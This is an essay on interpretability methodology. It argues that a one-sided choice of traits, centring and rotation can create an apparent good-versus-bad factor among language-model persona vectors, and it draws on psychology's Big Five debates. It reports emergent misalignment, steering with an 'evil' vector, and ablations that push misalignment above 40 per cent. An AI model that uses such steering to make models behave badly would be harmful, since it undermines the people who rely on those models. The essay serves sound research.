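# How the choice of traits builds a good-versus-bad factor into studies of language-model activations

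## Trait directions, factors and the claim of a good-versus-bad axis

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to work out the next word. A line of research that grew quickly in 2025 and 2026 uses activations to study what might be called a model's character. For each of several traits, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), researchers look for the pattern of activations that accompanies it and treat that pattern as a direction in the space of all possible activations. They then ask what these trait directions have in common. One answer in the literature is that the traits fall into order along an axis from bad to good. That answer is hard to judge without knowing which traits were studied, because traits chosen only from a list of faults already have something in common. Personality psychologists had the same problem decades ago with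 lists of words for human character.

Much of the interest in such an axis comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow fault sometimes behaves badly across many unrelated subjects. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who trained models to write code with security holes and saw misbehaviour across a broad range of other domains. A single shared axis would explain this, because training that moved the model toward "bad" in one subject would move it there in all of them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a roughly similar mechanism, in which a few shared directions support safe behaviour everywhere and narrow training suppresses or reverses them. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause of the broad spread contested.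 Africa and Irving do not believe there is one dimension of good versus evil, and wrote in a 2026 post for the research group Resolution that if there were, developers would only have to "pin down that one dimension to win".

### From activations to a trait direction

Text passes through a model's stack of layers as tokens (words or pieces of words), and after each layer every token has its own list of numbers, called activations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that several of these studies use, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token, according to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026). Each list is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and the difference between two points is an arrow with a direction and a length. A trait direction is the arrow from the model's activations when it does not show the trait to its activations when it does.

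The usual way of finding a trait direction comes from Runjin Chen and colleagues, who published it in July 2025 and called the result a persona vector. The procedure needs only a trait and a plain-language description of it, according to *Persona vectors* (2025), the AI company Anthropic's own summary of the work. Chen and colleagues applied it mainly to evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) follows the same procedure for a set of traits that includes empathy, and shows each step.

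The language model Claude Haiku 3.5 first wrote five pairs of system prompts, standing instructions that precede the user's message. One prompt in a pair told the model to respond with deep understanding and genuine care, and the other told it to respond with detachment and dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant. Claude Haiku also wrote 40 questions that would bring out empathy or the lack of it, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. The model under study, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then answered all 40 questions under each of the 10 prompts, giving 400 responses. Because the questions were the same for both kinds of prompt, their subject matter should largely cancel out when the responses are compared.

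A prompt does not always produce the intended response, so Karny and colleagues filtered the responses. A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each one for empathy from 0 to 100. They kept a response to an empathic prompt only if it scored above 50, and a response to a detached prompt only if it scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) adds a second condition, also from Chen and colleagues, that the response must score at least 50 for coherence.

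What remains is arithmetic. Average the activations over the tokens of each response, average again over all the surviving responses on each side, and subtract. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write this as

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x),

where D⁺ is the set of responses that express the trait, D⁻ the set that do not, and h(x) the average activation over response x at a given layer. The first sum runs over D⁺ and the second over D⁻. Each layer yields its own v, and researchers usually pick one near the middle of the model. To check the result they steer with it: they add a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing and see whether the trait grows stronger. When Chen and colleagues added the "evil" vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts.

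The judge is good enough for coarse sorting, but perhaps not for much more. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people agreed with the judge on 91 per cent of comparisons, but these were easy ones, between a response the judge had scored below 20 and another it had scored above 70. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave people the harder task of deciding which end of a trait scale a single response expressed, with "hard to tell" as an option. These annotators agreed with the judge 73 per cent of the time and with one another 76 per cent of the time.

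A difference of averages contains whatever differs on average between the two sets of responses. In the empathy example, the detached answers are presumably also colder in their wording, and the model wrote them while following an unkind instruction. The direction labelled "empathy" includes these differences as well as the difference in empathy.

Extraction can also fail, and it seems to fail more readily for bad traits. Zeng and colleagues could not extract "evil" from the open model gpt-oss-20b in the standard way, because the model refused to write the evil examples, which left D⁺ empty. Geng and colleagues found that prompting with the trait word alone suppressed answers for negative traits, so they told the model to be a fictional character known for the trait. A study's final trait set, meaning the traits whose directions the researchers analyse together, may therefore differ from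 their initial list in a way that depends on whether the traits are good or bad.

### Cosines, components and factors

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), and ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). For example, three invented trait directions in a two-dimensional activation space might be cruelty at (4, 3), sycophancy at (4, −3) and hallucination at (4, 0). The cosine similarity between cruelty and sycophancy is (16 − 9)/(5 × 5) = 0.28, and each has a cosine similarity of 16/(5 × 4) = 0.8 with hallucination.

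Whether 0.28 is large depends on the comparison. The cosine between two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically differs from zero by only about 0.017 (one over the square root of 3,584), so almost any pair of real trait directions will exceed chance. Chance is also a weak baseline because the trait directions come from one pipeline, with similar prompts and the same judge, which alone should make them somewhat similar.

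With dozens of traits, a table of pairwise cosines becomes unreadable, so researchers use principal component analysis. The first component is the direction u, of length one, that makes the sum of squared projections Σ(vᵢ·u)² largest. Each later component is the direction that makes this sum largest while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the example, the squared projections onto the horizontal direction are 16 for each trait, or 48 in all, and those onto the vertical direction are 9, 9 and 0, or 18 in all. The first component is therefore horizontal and accounts for 48/66, or 73 per cent, of the total.

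A loading measures how strongly a trait lines up with a component. Conventions vary, but a common choice is the cosine between the two. By that measure, cruelty loads 0.8 on the horizontal component and 0.6 on the vertical one, sycophancy loads 0.8 and −0.6, and hallucination loads 1 and 0.

These figures change if the data are centred, which means subtracting the average of all the trait directions before the analysis. The average of the three is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 3), (0, −3) and (0, 0). The first component is then vertical and accounts for all the variance. When traits share a large common part, the first component of uncentred data tends to follow that part. Centring removes the common part, so the first component shows how the traits differ. First components from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies made the same choice about centring. *The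 Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the mean before analysing directions for 275 character roles, and then ran a similar analysis on 240 traits.

Geng and colleagues point out that, for a trait with two named ends, turning *warm–cold* into *cold–warm* only reverses the sign of its loading. This holds exactly without centring. With centring, the flip also changes the average that is subtracted, so it can change the components themselves. A study that centres two-ended traits therefore needs a rule for which end comes first.

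Factor analysis is closely related to component analysis and is the standard tool of personality psychology. It assumes that each trait is a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus a remainder of its own. With one factor, this is xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ, where the weight λᵢ is called the loading. Component analysis redescribes all the variation, while factor analysis is meant to account only for the part that traits share. If the variables are standardised and there is one factor, the correlation between two traits should equal the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 imply correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

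Studies also relate traits to one another in different ways, so a "factor" in one need not be the same kind of thing as a "factor" in another. Psychologists usually correlate traits across people. Geng and colleagues correlated them across 2,000 fictional characters for their human data and across 3,584 activation coordinates for the model. Hunter and colleagues studied a model's behaviour. They raised one trait at a time, measured how 23 others changed, and found three clusters of traits that account for about half the variance.

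If an analysis keeps two components or factors, for example, many pairs of axes describe the space they span equally well. Choosing a pair is called rotation. An orthogonal rotation keeps the axes at right angles. The best-known method, varimax, makes the squared loadings on each axis as uneven as possible, so that a trait tends to load heavily on one axis and lightly on the others. An oblique rotation allows other angles, so the axes can correlate, and it also gives the strength of that correlation. The table shows the three invented traits, uncentred, under each treatment.

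| | Unrotated | Orthogonal (45°) | Oblique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.99, 0.14 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.80, −0.60 | 0.14, 0.99 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| Hallucination | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Cosine between the two axes | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

Rotation leaves the three traits unchanged, and every column describes them equally well. In the unrotated column, all three traits load 0.8 or more on one axis. The other columns have a "cruelty" axis and a "sycophancy" axis instead, and in the oblique solution what the traits share appears only as the 0.28 correlation between those axes. A general factor can therefore be present in the data but missing from a published table of loadings. Readers can check for one in the unrotated solution or in the correlations between oblique factors.

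### What a good-versus-bad axis would have to be

A report of a good-versus-bad axis can combine three claims that need different evidence: that undesirable traits share a direction, that this direction is the largest in the trait set, and that it encodes good versus bad.

The easiest claim to show is that trait directions have something in common. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extracted seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. In all four of their main models, the cosines were positive among the traits that count in favour of alignment and among those that count against it, but ran from −0.20 to −0.45 between the two groups. Soligo, in seminar slides from Imperial College London (2025), reported much higher values, above 0.8, but these compared the directions of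 misalignment in models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice or extreme sports. Both results are evidence of a common direction, but neither measures how much of the whole trait space it takes up or shows what it stands for.

The size of a component depends on the trait set as much as on the model. Geng and colleagues analysed 385 traits, far more than most studies, and their largest component, at 37 per cent of the variance, had to do with intellectual competence: *knowledgeable–ignorant*, *diligent–lazy*, *vague–precise*. Warmth and pleasantness came second, at 22 per cent. This is a counterexample to a dominant moral axis in the narrow sense. But it is also better to be knowledgeable than ignorant, and Rosenberg and colleagues, who found the same two dimensions in human judgments in 1968, described them as a social good–bad axis and an intellectual good–bad axis. On that reading,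 evaluation is present throughout the space, but one axis is not enough to describe it.

Nghiem and colleagues report an axis with harmlessness and helpfulness at one end and power-seeking at the other. It explains 78.6 per cent of the variance in how models moved during training, as measured along seven trait directions. This figure does not measure how the directions are arranged relative to one another. The researchers checked whether overlap between the directions had inflated it. With the overlap removed, the first component still explained between 67.2 and 98.3 per cent of the variance, depending on the model.

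The claim about what the factor means is the hardest to establish. At a minimum, someone has to rate how desirable each trait is without seeing the analysis, and the loadings have to follow those ratings. Even then, another interpretation may fit equally well. In Lu and colleagues' study, the first component of 240 traits has *conscientious*, *methodical* and *calm* at one end and *flippant*, *mercurial* and *bitter* at the other. The researchers interpret it as similarity to the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train a chat model to play. In one of the models they studied, *whimsical* and *goofy* are near the end opposite the Assistant. Few people would call those traits moral faults, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

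The two readings are hard to separate because developers train the Assistant to have desirable traits. In a study by Zeng and colleagues, a psychologist who had not seen the results marked 17 traits of a clinician as desirable or undesirable. Two models showed six of the seven desirable traits by default and none of the ten undesirable ones. Ranking traits like these by how good they are would give almost the same order as ranking them by how Assistant-like they are.

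Deleting or amplifying a direction can show that it affects behaviour, which is a separate question from what it represents. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues worked with directions that they describe as isolating "social valence", including the "evil" persona vector. Deleting these directions raised misalignment above 40 per cent, and amplifying them brought it below 3 per cent. In Soligo's experiments, deleting the misalignment direction instead made misaligned models behave well again. The two groups obtained their directions in different ways, so the results need not conflict, but a direction's label is evidently a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

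### Desirability and tone

The word "valence" can mean desirability or tone, and a study of trait directions has to distinguish them. Desirability is how good or bad people think it is to have a trait. Tone is how pleasant or harsh text sounds when it expresses the trait.

Psychologists measure desirability by asking people to rate trait words. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) compares such ratings for 100 adjectives, on a scale from −3 (very undesirable) to +3 (very desirable), with ratings that language models gave on a scale from 1 to 9. The models rated how desirable each trait is in an adult person. These ratings don't quite apply to an AI system, in which ambition, for example, might deserve a lower rating. Tone needs separate ratings, of responses rather than trait words, because the same trait can be expressed in gentle or rough language.

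Most desirable traits, such as kindness, usually sound pleasant, and most undesirable traits, such as cruelty, usually sound harsh. Sycophancy is an exception because it is undesirable but pleasant to read. *SYNC* (2026) defines it as fitting the answer to the user's stated position and putting flattery ahead of factual accuracy, and groups it with evil and hallucination as the traits of an assistant that stays agreeable while being unsafe. Blunt honesty is also an exception, because it is desirable but sounds harsh. For example, a reviewer who writes "the proof fails at line three, and the rest depends on it" is helping the author.

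The usual procedure averages activations over the words of the responses, so a trait direction can easily pick up their tone. The second component in Geng and colleagues' study seems to mix tone with desirability. Its high-loading traits include *cruel–kind* and *forgiving–vengeful*, which are about how one treats people, and *sunny–gloomy* and *grumpy–cheery*, which are closer to mood. Ordinary virtues and vices cannot show whether an axis follows desirability or tone, because both put those traits in the same order. Adding sycophancy and blunt honesty to the list would help distinguish them. An axis that follows desirability will put sycophancy on the same side as cruelty and blunt honesty on the same side as kindness, while an axis that follows tone will do the reverse.

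## How a one-sided list of traits produces the factor

A study can show that an axis follows desirability only if its traits differ in desirability. Many trait sets contain mostly undesirable traits, because people who study the safety of language models mostly want to detect and prevent faults. Zeng and colleagues, for example, count evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the traits that Chen and colleagues made standard, among the canonical failure modes of chat models. Analysing a list like this will usually turn up a large shared component, but cannot show that the component is related to desirability. The choice of traits also helps determine how large the component is.

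### Why a list of faults cannot identify desirability

The natural test of a good-versus-bad factor is to plot each trait's loading against its rated desirability and fit a line. If trait i has desirability dᵢ and loading ℓᵢ, with averages d̄ and ℓ̄, the slope of the line is

slope = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄) / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)².

Suppose every trait on the list has a desirability of −2 on the scale from −3 to +3. Each dᵢ then equals the mean d̄, so the slope is zero divided by zero. The slope is not identified, meaning that the data are compatible with any relation between desirability and loading, including none. More prompts, more responses or a larger model will not help, because the desirability of the traits still does not vary.

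Some faults are worse than others, as cruelty is worse than vagueness, but a narrow range of ratings makes the correlation much weaker. Suppose that in a broad trait pool the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and correlate 0.8 with the loadings. In a list of faults whose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4, the same line with the same scatter around it gives a correlation of only 0.26. With ten traits, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A study of ten faults would therefore probably miss a strong relation, and a null result would not rule one out.

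Anything else the faults have in common explains the component equally well. Harsh wording is one candidate. Exaggeration is another, because the model is explicitly prompted to show the trait and the judge discards responses that show too little of it, so the remaining examples are probably overdrawn. Role-play may also contribute, since the model shows the trait because it is following a prompt. Another candidate is departure from the default assistant, which is how Lu and colleagues interpret their first component.

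The extraction procedure can build departure from the default into trait directions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extracts directions for sycophancy and hallucination by Chen and colleagues' method. The positive prompts encourage the trait, and the negative prompts ask the model to be helpful, as a standard system prompt would. Both directions are therefore differences from much the same baseline.

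Subtracting the same helpful baseline from every trait can make unrelated traits look similar. Let pᵢ be the average activation when the model shows trait i, and h the average when it is merely being helpful, both measured from a common centre. Suppose that the p's and h are all at right angles to one another. The trait directions are pᵢ − h, and the dot product of any two of them is h·h, because every other term is zero. If each p has length 1 and h has length 0.75, the dot product is 0.5625, the squared length of each direction is 1 + 0.5625, and the cosine similarity is 0.5625/1.5625 = 0.36. If h is as long as the p's, the cosine similarity is 0.5. All that any two traits would share is −h, the direction away from the helpful response. A list of faults leaves out traits such as kindness and whimsy, which would also share this direction if they were extracted against the same prompt.

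Hunter and colleagues found a similar shared component in a trait set that was not one-sided. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits, one at a time, and measured how each fine-tuning shifted the average activations on 50 neutral prompts. The traits included honesty-humility and caring about humans as well as resource acquisition. All 276 pairwise cosines between the shifts were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. The main reason was an axis that seemed to reflect fine-tuning itself and made up about half the length of each shift. After they removed this axis, the shifts for traits at opposite ends of their behavioural analysis were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

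Training caused these shifts, so they are not quite the same as the trait directions found by prompting. Training on virtues and training on faults moved the model the same way, so the researchers could see that the axis was unrelated to either. If they had trained only on faults, the same axis would have appeared, and "misalignment" would have seemed a reasonable name for it.

Researchers usually name a factor after the traits with the highest loadings. Hunter and colleagues name their behavioural factors this way, but caution that such a label describes the dominant loadings and need not describe a shared construct. If every trait on the list is a fault, the highest-loading traits will be faults whatever the component represents, and the name will be a word for badness. In the 2023 lecture *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, Revelle, a psychologist who has worked with factors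 for decades, calls them "convenient fictions" for organising a table of correlations, which is easy to forget once a factor has a name.

### The shared-direction model

A simple model shows how the number and kind of traits affect the size of the component. Give every trait direction length one and write it as

vᵢ = a·g + √(1 − a²)·uᵢ.

Here g is a direction that all the traits share, and uᵢ is the part specific to trait i. Both have length one, and the u's are at right angles to g and to one another. The number a is the loading of each trait on g. This is the one-factor model of factor analysis with equal loadings, which goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on mental tests. The model is the same whether g is badness, harshness or the direction away from the helpful response.

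The cosine similarity between any two traits is a², because they share only g. With a = 0.6 it is 0.36, the figure in the calculation above. That value is realistic, since in three of the four main models Nghiem and colleagues studied, the average cosine similarity among the directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) was between 0.37 and 0.38. In the fourth it was 0.24.

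Without centring, the first component of n such traits points along their sum, because no trait stands out from the rest. The sum of ten undesirable traits with a = 0.6 is 6g plus 0.8 times each of the ten u's, so its squared length is 36 + 10 × 0.64 = 42.4. Each trait contributes a tenth of the length of this sum, and the ten squared projections onto it add up to 42.4/10 = 4.24. The quantity that results, the sum of squared projections onto a component, is called the component's eigenvalue. The general formula is

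largest eigenvalue = 1 + (n − 1)a².

The other n − 1 eigenvalues are all 1 − a², which is 0.64 here. *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017) gives the same result for any set of variables with equal correlations. The eigenvalues of n directions of length one sum to n, so the first component accounts for 4.24 out of 10, or 42 per cent, and each of the others for 6.4 per cent.

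In this case, the 42 per cent is only the average of all the entries in the table of cosines, including the diagonal: (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.36)/100 = 0.424. It adds no information to the cosines, although a chart of these figures would show one tall bar followed by nine short ones, which looks like a discovery. All ten traits have the same loading on the component, 0.65, which is slightly above 0.6 because the component includes a little of each u. The component's cosine with g is 0.92.

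The length of the list also affects the size of the first component. With the same a, the first component accounts for 57 per cent of the variance with three traits, 42 per cent with ten and 37 per cent with a hundred. The figure for a short list is high partly because there are so few components to share the variance. Even three directions with nothing in common would have components of 33 per cent each. A percentage from a study of five or seven traits is therefore not comparable with one from a study of hundreds.

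Now suppose the researchers add ten neutral traits unrelated to g and to one another. Each new trait adds a component with an eigenvalue of 1. The component along g still has an eigenvalue of 4.24, but the total is now 20. Its share therefore falls to 21 per cent, even though the undesirable traits are as similar to one another as before.

Neutral traits such as formality, verbosity and a liking for lists may also share a direction, in this case one of style. If each of the ten neutral traits loads 0.7 on this direction, and the direction is unrelated to g, the style component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.49 = 5.41, or 27 per cent of the total. Style is then the first component, and the component shared by the undesirable traits is second, at 21 per cent.

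This order depends on how many traits of each kind are on the list. With ten undesirable traits and seven neutral ones, style has an eigenvalue of 3.94 and ranks second. Adding an eighth neutral trait raises the eigenvalue to 4.43 and moves style to first, so a single trait can change which component a paper would call dominant. With all ten neutral traits, g regains first place when the number of undesirable traits reaches fourteen.

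For long lists, a component's share is roughly the fraction of the list that belongs to it, multiplied by a². A component can therefore be large because its traits are closely related or because there are many of them, and the percentage alone does not show which. In Geng and colleagues' analysis of 385 traits, competence came ahead of warmth. This may be because the model represents competence more strongly or because the list contains more words for it.

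Nghiem and colleagues ran a control that shows the effect of correlated traits in real data. They replaced each shift caused by training with a random one of the same length, so that the shifts had no common direction, and measured these along their seven trait directions. Across 1,000 trials, the 95th percentile for the share of variance explained by the largest component was between 64 and 78 per cent, depending on the model. Some of this must be due to the small number of shifts, 12 per model, and to their unequal lengths. The largest component of the real shifts explained between 85 and almost 100 per cent. This justifies the researchers' claim that correlation among the traits does not explain their result, though the proper baseline for their figures is 64 to 78 per cent rather than zero.

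### A first component need not be common to every trait

The model assumes that a general factor, g, exists. A large first component does not prove that it does, even when all the traits in the list are similar to one another.

In an invented example, cruelty is equal parts harshness and theatricality, sycophancy is equal parts theatricality and inaccuracy, and paranoia is equal parts inaccuracy and harshness. Each pair of traits shares one ingredient, and the three ingredients are at right angles to one another, so each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. Although no ingredient belongs to all three traits, the first component accounts for 67 per cent of the total, and every trait has a loading of 0.82 on it. A shared-direction model with a² = 0.5 would give the same cosines and the same component.

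In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi applies this argument to the general factor of intelligence, or g. He explains that when all the correlations among a set of variables are positive, the leading factor must have a positive loading on every variable. He generated 1,000 random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no underlying causes, and a single factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average. In his first example, the factor described 56 per cent, which rose to 68 per cent when he dropped the one test it described badly, as a researcher tidying up a questionnaire might. Someone who removes "hallucination" from a list of faults because it fits poorly with the rest would be doing the same thing.

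Revelle and Wilt (2010), in *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality*, show that a set of variables can have a large first factor without having a general factor. They constructed four sets of six variables. In every set, the average correlation is 0.3 and the largest eigenvalue is 2.5, which is 42 per cent of the total, the same as for the ten undesirable traits above. In one set, every correlation is 0.3. In another, the variables form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group and zero between the groups. A general factor accounts for 72 per cent of the variance in the total score in the first of these sets and none of it in the second.

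A reader who sees only "the first component explains 42 per cent" cannot tell these cases apart. The full table of cosines would show the difference, so a study that reports a shared factor should include the table.

Revelle and Wilt also show that choosing which end of each variable to count as positive can make a general factor appear. They took 24 items spread evenly around a circle, an arrangement that has no general factor, and reversed half of them. The same calculation then attributed 72 per cent of the variance to a general factor. Researchers make the same type of choice when they name every trait by its bad end, listing *cruel* and *lazy* instead of *kind* and *diligent*. This makes positive cosines more likely, and people tend to read a table of positive cosines as a general factor.

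### What centring does

The results so far are for uncentred data. Centring changes them completely, and it changes them most for a one-sided list.

The average of the ten undesirable traits is 0.6g plus a small remainder from the u's. Every trait contains the same amount of g, so subtracting the average from each trait removes g entirely. This leaves nine components of equal size, each with an eigenvalue of 0.64, or 11 per cent of the reduced total of 5.76. Centring also changes the cosine similarity of every pair from 0.36 to −1/9, or about −0.11. A centred study of ten equally undesirable traits would therefore find no good-versus-bad factor, however strong the shared direction is.

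Kim and You (2023) explain the general reason in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*. They show that without centring, the largest component lies close to the average when the average is long compared with the spread of the data, and that this becomes more likely as the number of observations grows. In the example, the largest component matches the average exactly. The average of the ten traits has a squared length of 0.424, and ten times this is the eigenvalue of 4.24.

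If the first uncentred component lies along the average, centring deletes it and every later component moves up one place, according to *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022). The first component of a centred study then corresponds to the second component of an uncentred one.

The nine equal components have no definite directions, because any rotation of them is equally good. Software will still return nine particular axes in a particular order. With real data, small differences among the traits determine those axes and their order, and with few responses per trait, some of those differences are noise. A researcher could easily name the top axis even though its direction may partly reflect noise.

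The shared direction survives centring only if the traits contain different amounts of it. Suppose the list has five undesirable traits with a loading of +0.6 on g and five desirable traits with a loading of −0.6. The amounts of g now cancel in the average, so centring leaves them unchanged, and the component along g keeps its eigenvalue of 4.24. Centring still removes the average of the u's, so the total drops to 9.36 and the share of g is 45 per cent.

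Even one desirable trait among nine undesirable ones brings the component back, at 27 per cent. But this component is a poor measure of g, because it mostly separates the one desirable trait from the rest and so includes much of what is specific to that trait. If the trait were honesty, the component would partly reflect honesty in particular. The component's cosine with g is 0.82, compared with 0.92 for the balanced list, and its absolute cosine with the desirable trait's own u is 0.55.

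Centring can also combine two unrelated factors into one component. When the ten undesirable traits are analysed with the ten neutral traits that share a style, g and style are separate components without centring. With centring, the largest component is a mixture of g and style and accounts for 32 per cent of the total. It has all the undesirable traits at one end and all the neutral traits at the other, so someone who expected a moral axis could mistake it for one.

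| Trait set (a = 0.6 on g) | Centred | Largest component | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 undesirable | No | g | 42% |
| 10 undesirable, 10 unrelated neutral | No | g | 21% |
| 10 undesirable, 10 neutral sharing a style | No | Style (g is second, at 21%) | 27% |
| 10 undesirable | Yes | None: nine are tied | 11% each |
| 9 undesirable, 1 desirable | Yes | g, mixed with the one desirable trait | 27% |
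| 5 undesirable, 5 desirable | Yes | g | 45% |
| 10 undesirable, 10 neutral sharing a style | Yes | Contrast between g and style | 32% |

In practice, faults contain different amounts of g, so centring a one-sided list leaves some of it behind. The more the faults differ in g, the more remains. Centring can therefore leave less g in a list of ten faults that all load strongly on it than in a list of ten that load on it unevenly.

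### Near-synonyms as extra votes

The first component is the direction that maximizes the sum of the traits' squared projections, and each trait on the list adds one term to that sum. A trait listed under four names therefore counts four times in determining where the component points.

Traits can have very similar directions in activation space without being synonyms. In *PERSONA* (2026), a study of how to control a model's personality by adding and subtracting trait directions, *calm* and *dependable* have a cosine similarity of 0.75, which the researchers attribute to a cultural stereotype in the training text. Traits also don't have to be equally desirable to have a high cosine similarity. *Outgoing* and *careless* have a similarity of 0.64, although most people would call only *careless* a fault.

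Suppose that four of the ten undesirable traits are words for cruelty, such as *cruel*, *brutal*, *vicious* and *callous*, with cosines of 0.75 between them, and that all the other cosines stay at 0.36. The first component's share of the variance rises from 42 to 48 per cent. The four cruelty words now have loadings of 0.82 on it and the other six traits 0.59, compared with 0.65 for all ten before. If the researchers name the component after its highest-loading traits, they will call it "cruelty" or "malice". They would have found a different factor if they had used four words for dishonesty instead.

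Near-synonyms can also create a component by themselves. Six words for calmness with pairwise cosines of 0.75, unrelated to anything else on the list, have an eigenvalue of 1 + 5 × 0.75 = 4.75. Ten varied faults have an eigenvalue of 4.24, so an uncentred analysis of all sixteen traits would put calmness first. This would happen because the list has six near-synonyms for calmness, and English has many words for some traits and few for others. Psychologists who built questionnaires out of trait words had to deal with the same unevenness.

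However, removing near-synonyms can itself bias the result. A researcher has to decide how similar two traits must be before dropping one, and if faults really are alike, a strict limit will remove the similarity the study is about. It is safer to choose which traits to drop from the meanings of the words, before extracting any directions, than from the cosines between the directions afterwards.

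### What the selection of traits does not do

The choice of traits changes the share of g, but not how similar the undesirable traits are to each other. The uncentred cosine between cruelty and sycophancy depends only on those two directions. In the example, adding ten neutral traits cut the share of g from 42 to 21 per cent but left every cosine between undesirable traits at 0.36. If real undesirable traits had cosines near zero, even a completely one-sided list of distinct ones would not give them a large shared component.

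Nghiem and colleagues' results suggest that undesirable traits do resemble one another, but that the degree varies by model. The average cosine among their three undesirable traits, sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence, was 0.37 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.29 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.21 in Mistral 7B and only 0.01 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Three traits are a small sample, and it is doubtful that confidence is a fault. Still, in all four models the desirable traits were more alike than the undesirable ones, which one would not expect if shared badness were the main reason traits resembled one another.

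The same figures allow a rough test of the shared-direction model. If one direction ran through both groups and the traits in each group had similar loadings on it, the cosine between the groups would be about minus the square root of the product of the average cosines within each group. For Qwen this is −√(0.244 × 0.007), or −0.04. The measured value was −0.20, and the groups were also somewhat more opposed than predicted in the other three language models. The prompts may be part of the reason. One negative prompt for power-seeking told the model to be "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", which is close to a definition of corrigibility, another trait on the list. The two directions would then be opposed partly because the researchers defined one against the other. Balancing the trait set would not fix this, because the problem lies in how the directions were extracted.

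Dropping traits can also leave the pattern among the remaining ones intact. Nghiem and colleagues removed traits from their set of seven and recomputed the first component of the training shifts each time. With only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility left, its cosine with the original component fell to 0.70, which they describe as the structure degrading. But the original component had loadings of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.21 on those three traits, and the square root of the sum of their squares is also 0.70. No component restricted to the three traits could have had a higher cosine, so their relative loadings barely changed. The cosine fell because the component no longer included the four deleted traits, such as helpfulness and power-seeking. Deleting them also removed some of the words a researcher would have used to name the component.

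## Choosing where the traits come from

The percentage of variance that a component explains depends on how many traits of each kind are on the list, so readers need to know where the list came from. Researchers can pick traits by hand or sample them from a defined pool. A hand-picked list reflects the interests of the people who wrote it, and there is no larger collection to compare it with. A sample at least estimates how the traits in its pool are arranged. But someone still has to decide what belongs in the pool, and psychologists found that this decision could add or remove a factor made of words such as *evil*.

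### The dictionary as a trait pool

The number of possible questionnaire items is unlimited, so it is hard to say what a representative sample of them would be. Psychologists therefore turned to single words, because a language has a finite number of them. They relied on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that people coin words for the differences between people that matter to them, and more words for the differences that matter more.

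In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed nearly 18,000 words for human traits from an unabridged dictionary, and most later work draws on their list. *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors* (Johnson, 2023) reports that they suggested shortening it by keeping words for real and stable tendencies, such as *aggressive* and *sociable*. They would remove words for temporary states (*frantic*), value judgements (*worthy*) and characteristics only remotely related to personality (*lean*). About a quarter of the words remained.

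Most later studies applied similar rules and found about five factors, now known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. In a 1987 study, Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller included the value judgements that those rules excluded. *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors* (Saucier, 1997) describes how they divided a dictionary into about sixty sections, chose seven or eight pages at random from each, and took the first adjective on each page that fitted "tends to be" or "is often". When 585 students rated themselves on the resulting 400 terms, their ratings produced seven factors. Five roughly matched the Big Five. The other two were Positive Valence, with words such as *outstanding*, and Negative Valence, with words such as *evil* and *vicious*. Psychologists call this structure the Big Seven.

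Saucier objects that choosing pages at random does not give a random sample of words. Familiar adjectives are concentrated on the pages for prefixes such as *self-*, *un-* and *well-*, but the method could take only one from each page. On other pages it selected words that hardly anyone uses, such as *rhadamanthine*. The Big Seven studies therefore differed from the Big Five studies both in how they sampled words and in whether they allowed evaluative ones, and either difference could have produced the extra factors.

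### Five factors or seven

To isolate the effect of the word list, Saucier varied the selection of words and kept the people and the method of analysis the same. He began with an existing classification of the Allport and Odbert list and removed most words marked as difficult, slangy or vague. Then 83 students rated how often people use each of 3,346 adjectives to describe someone. Another 112 judges rated the most familiar ones again, and he kept the top 500, after replacing 14 unsuitable words such as *pregnant*. The student judges and the local residents among the 112 agreed on more than 80 per cent of the top 500. Another researcher who followed this procedure should therefore get much the same list, which is not true of picking words by hand.

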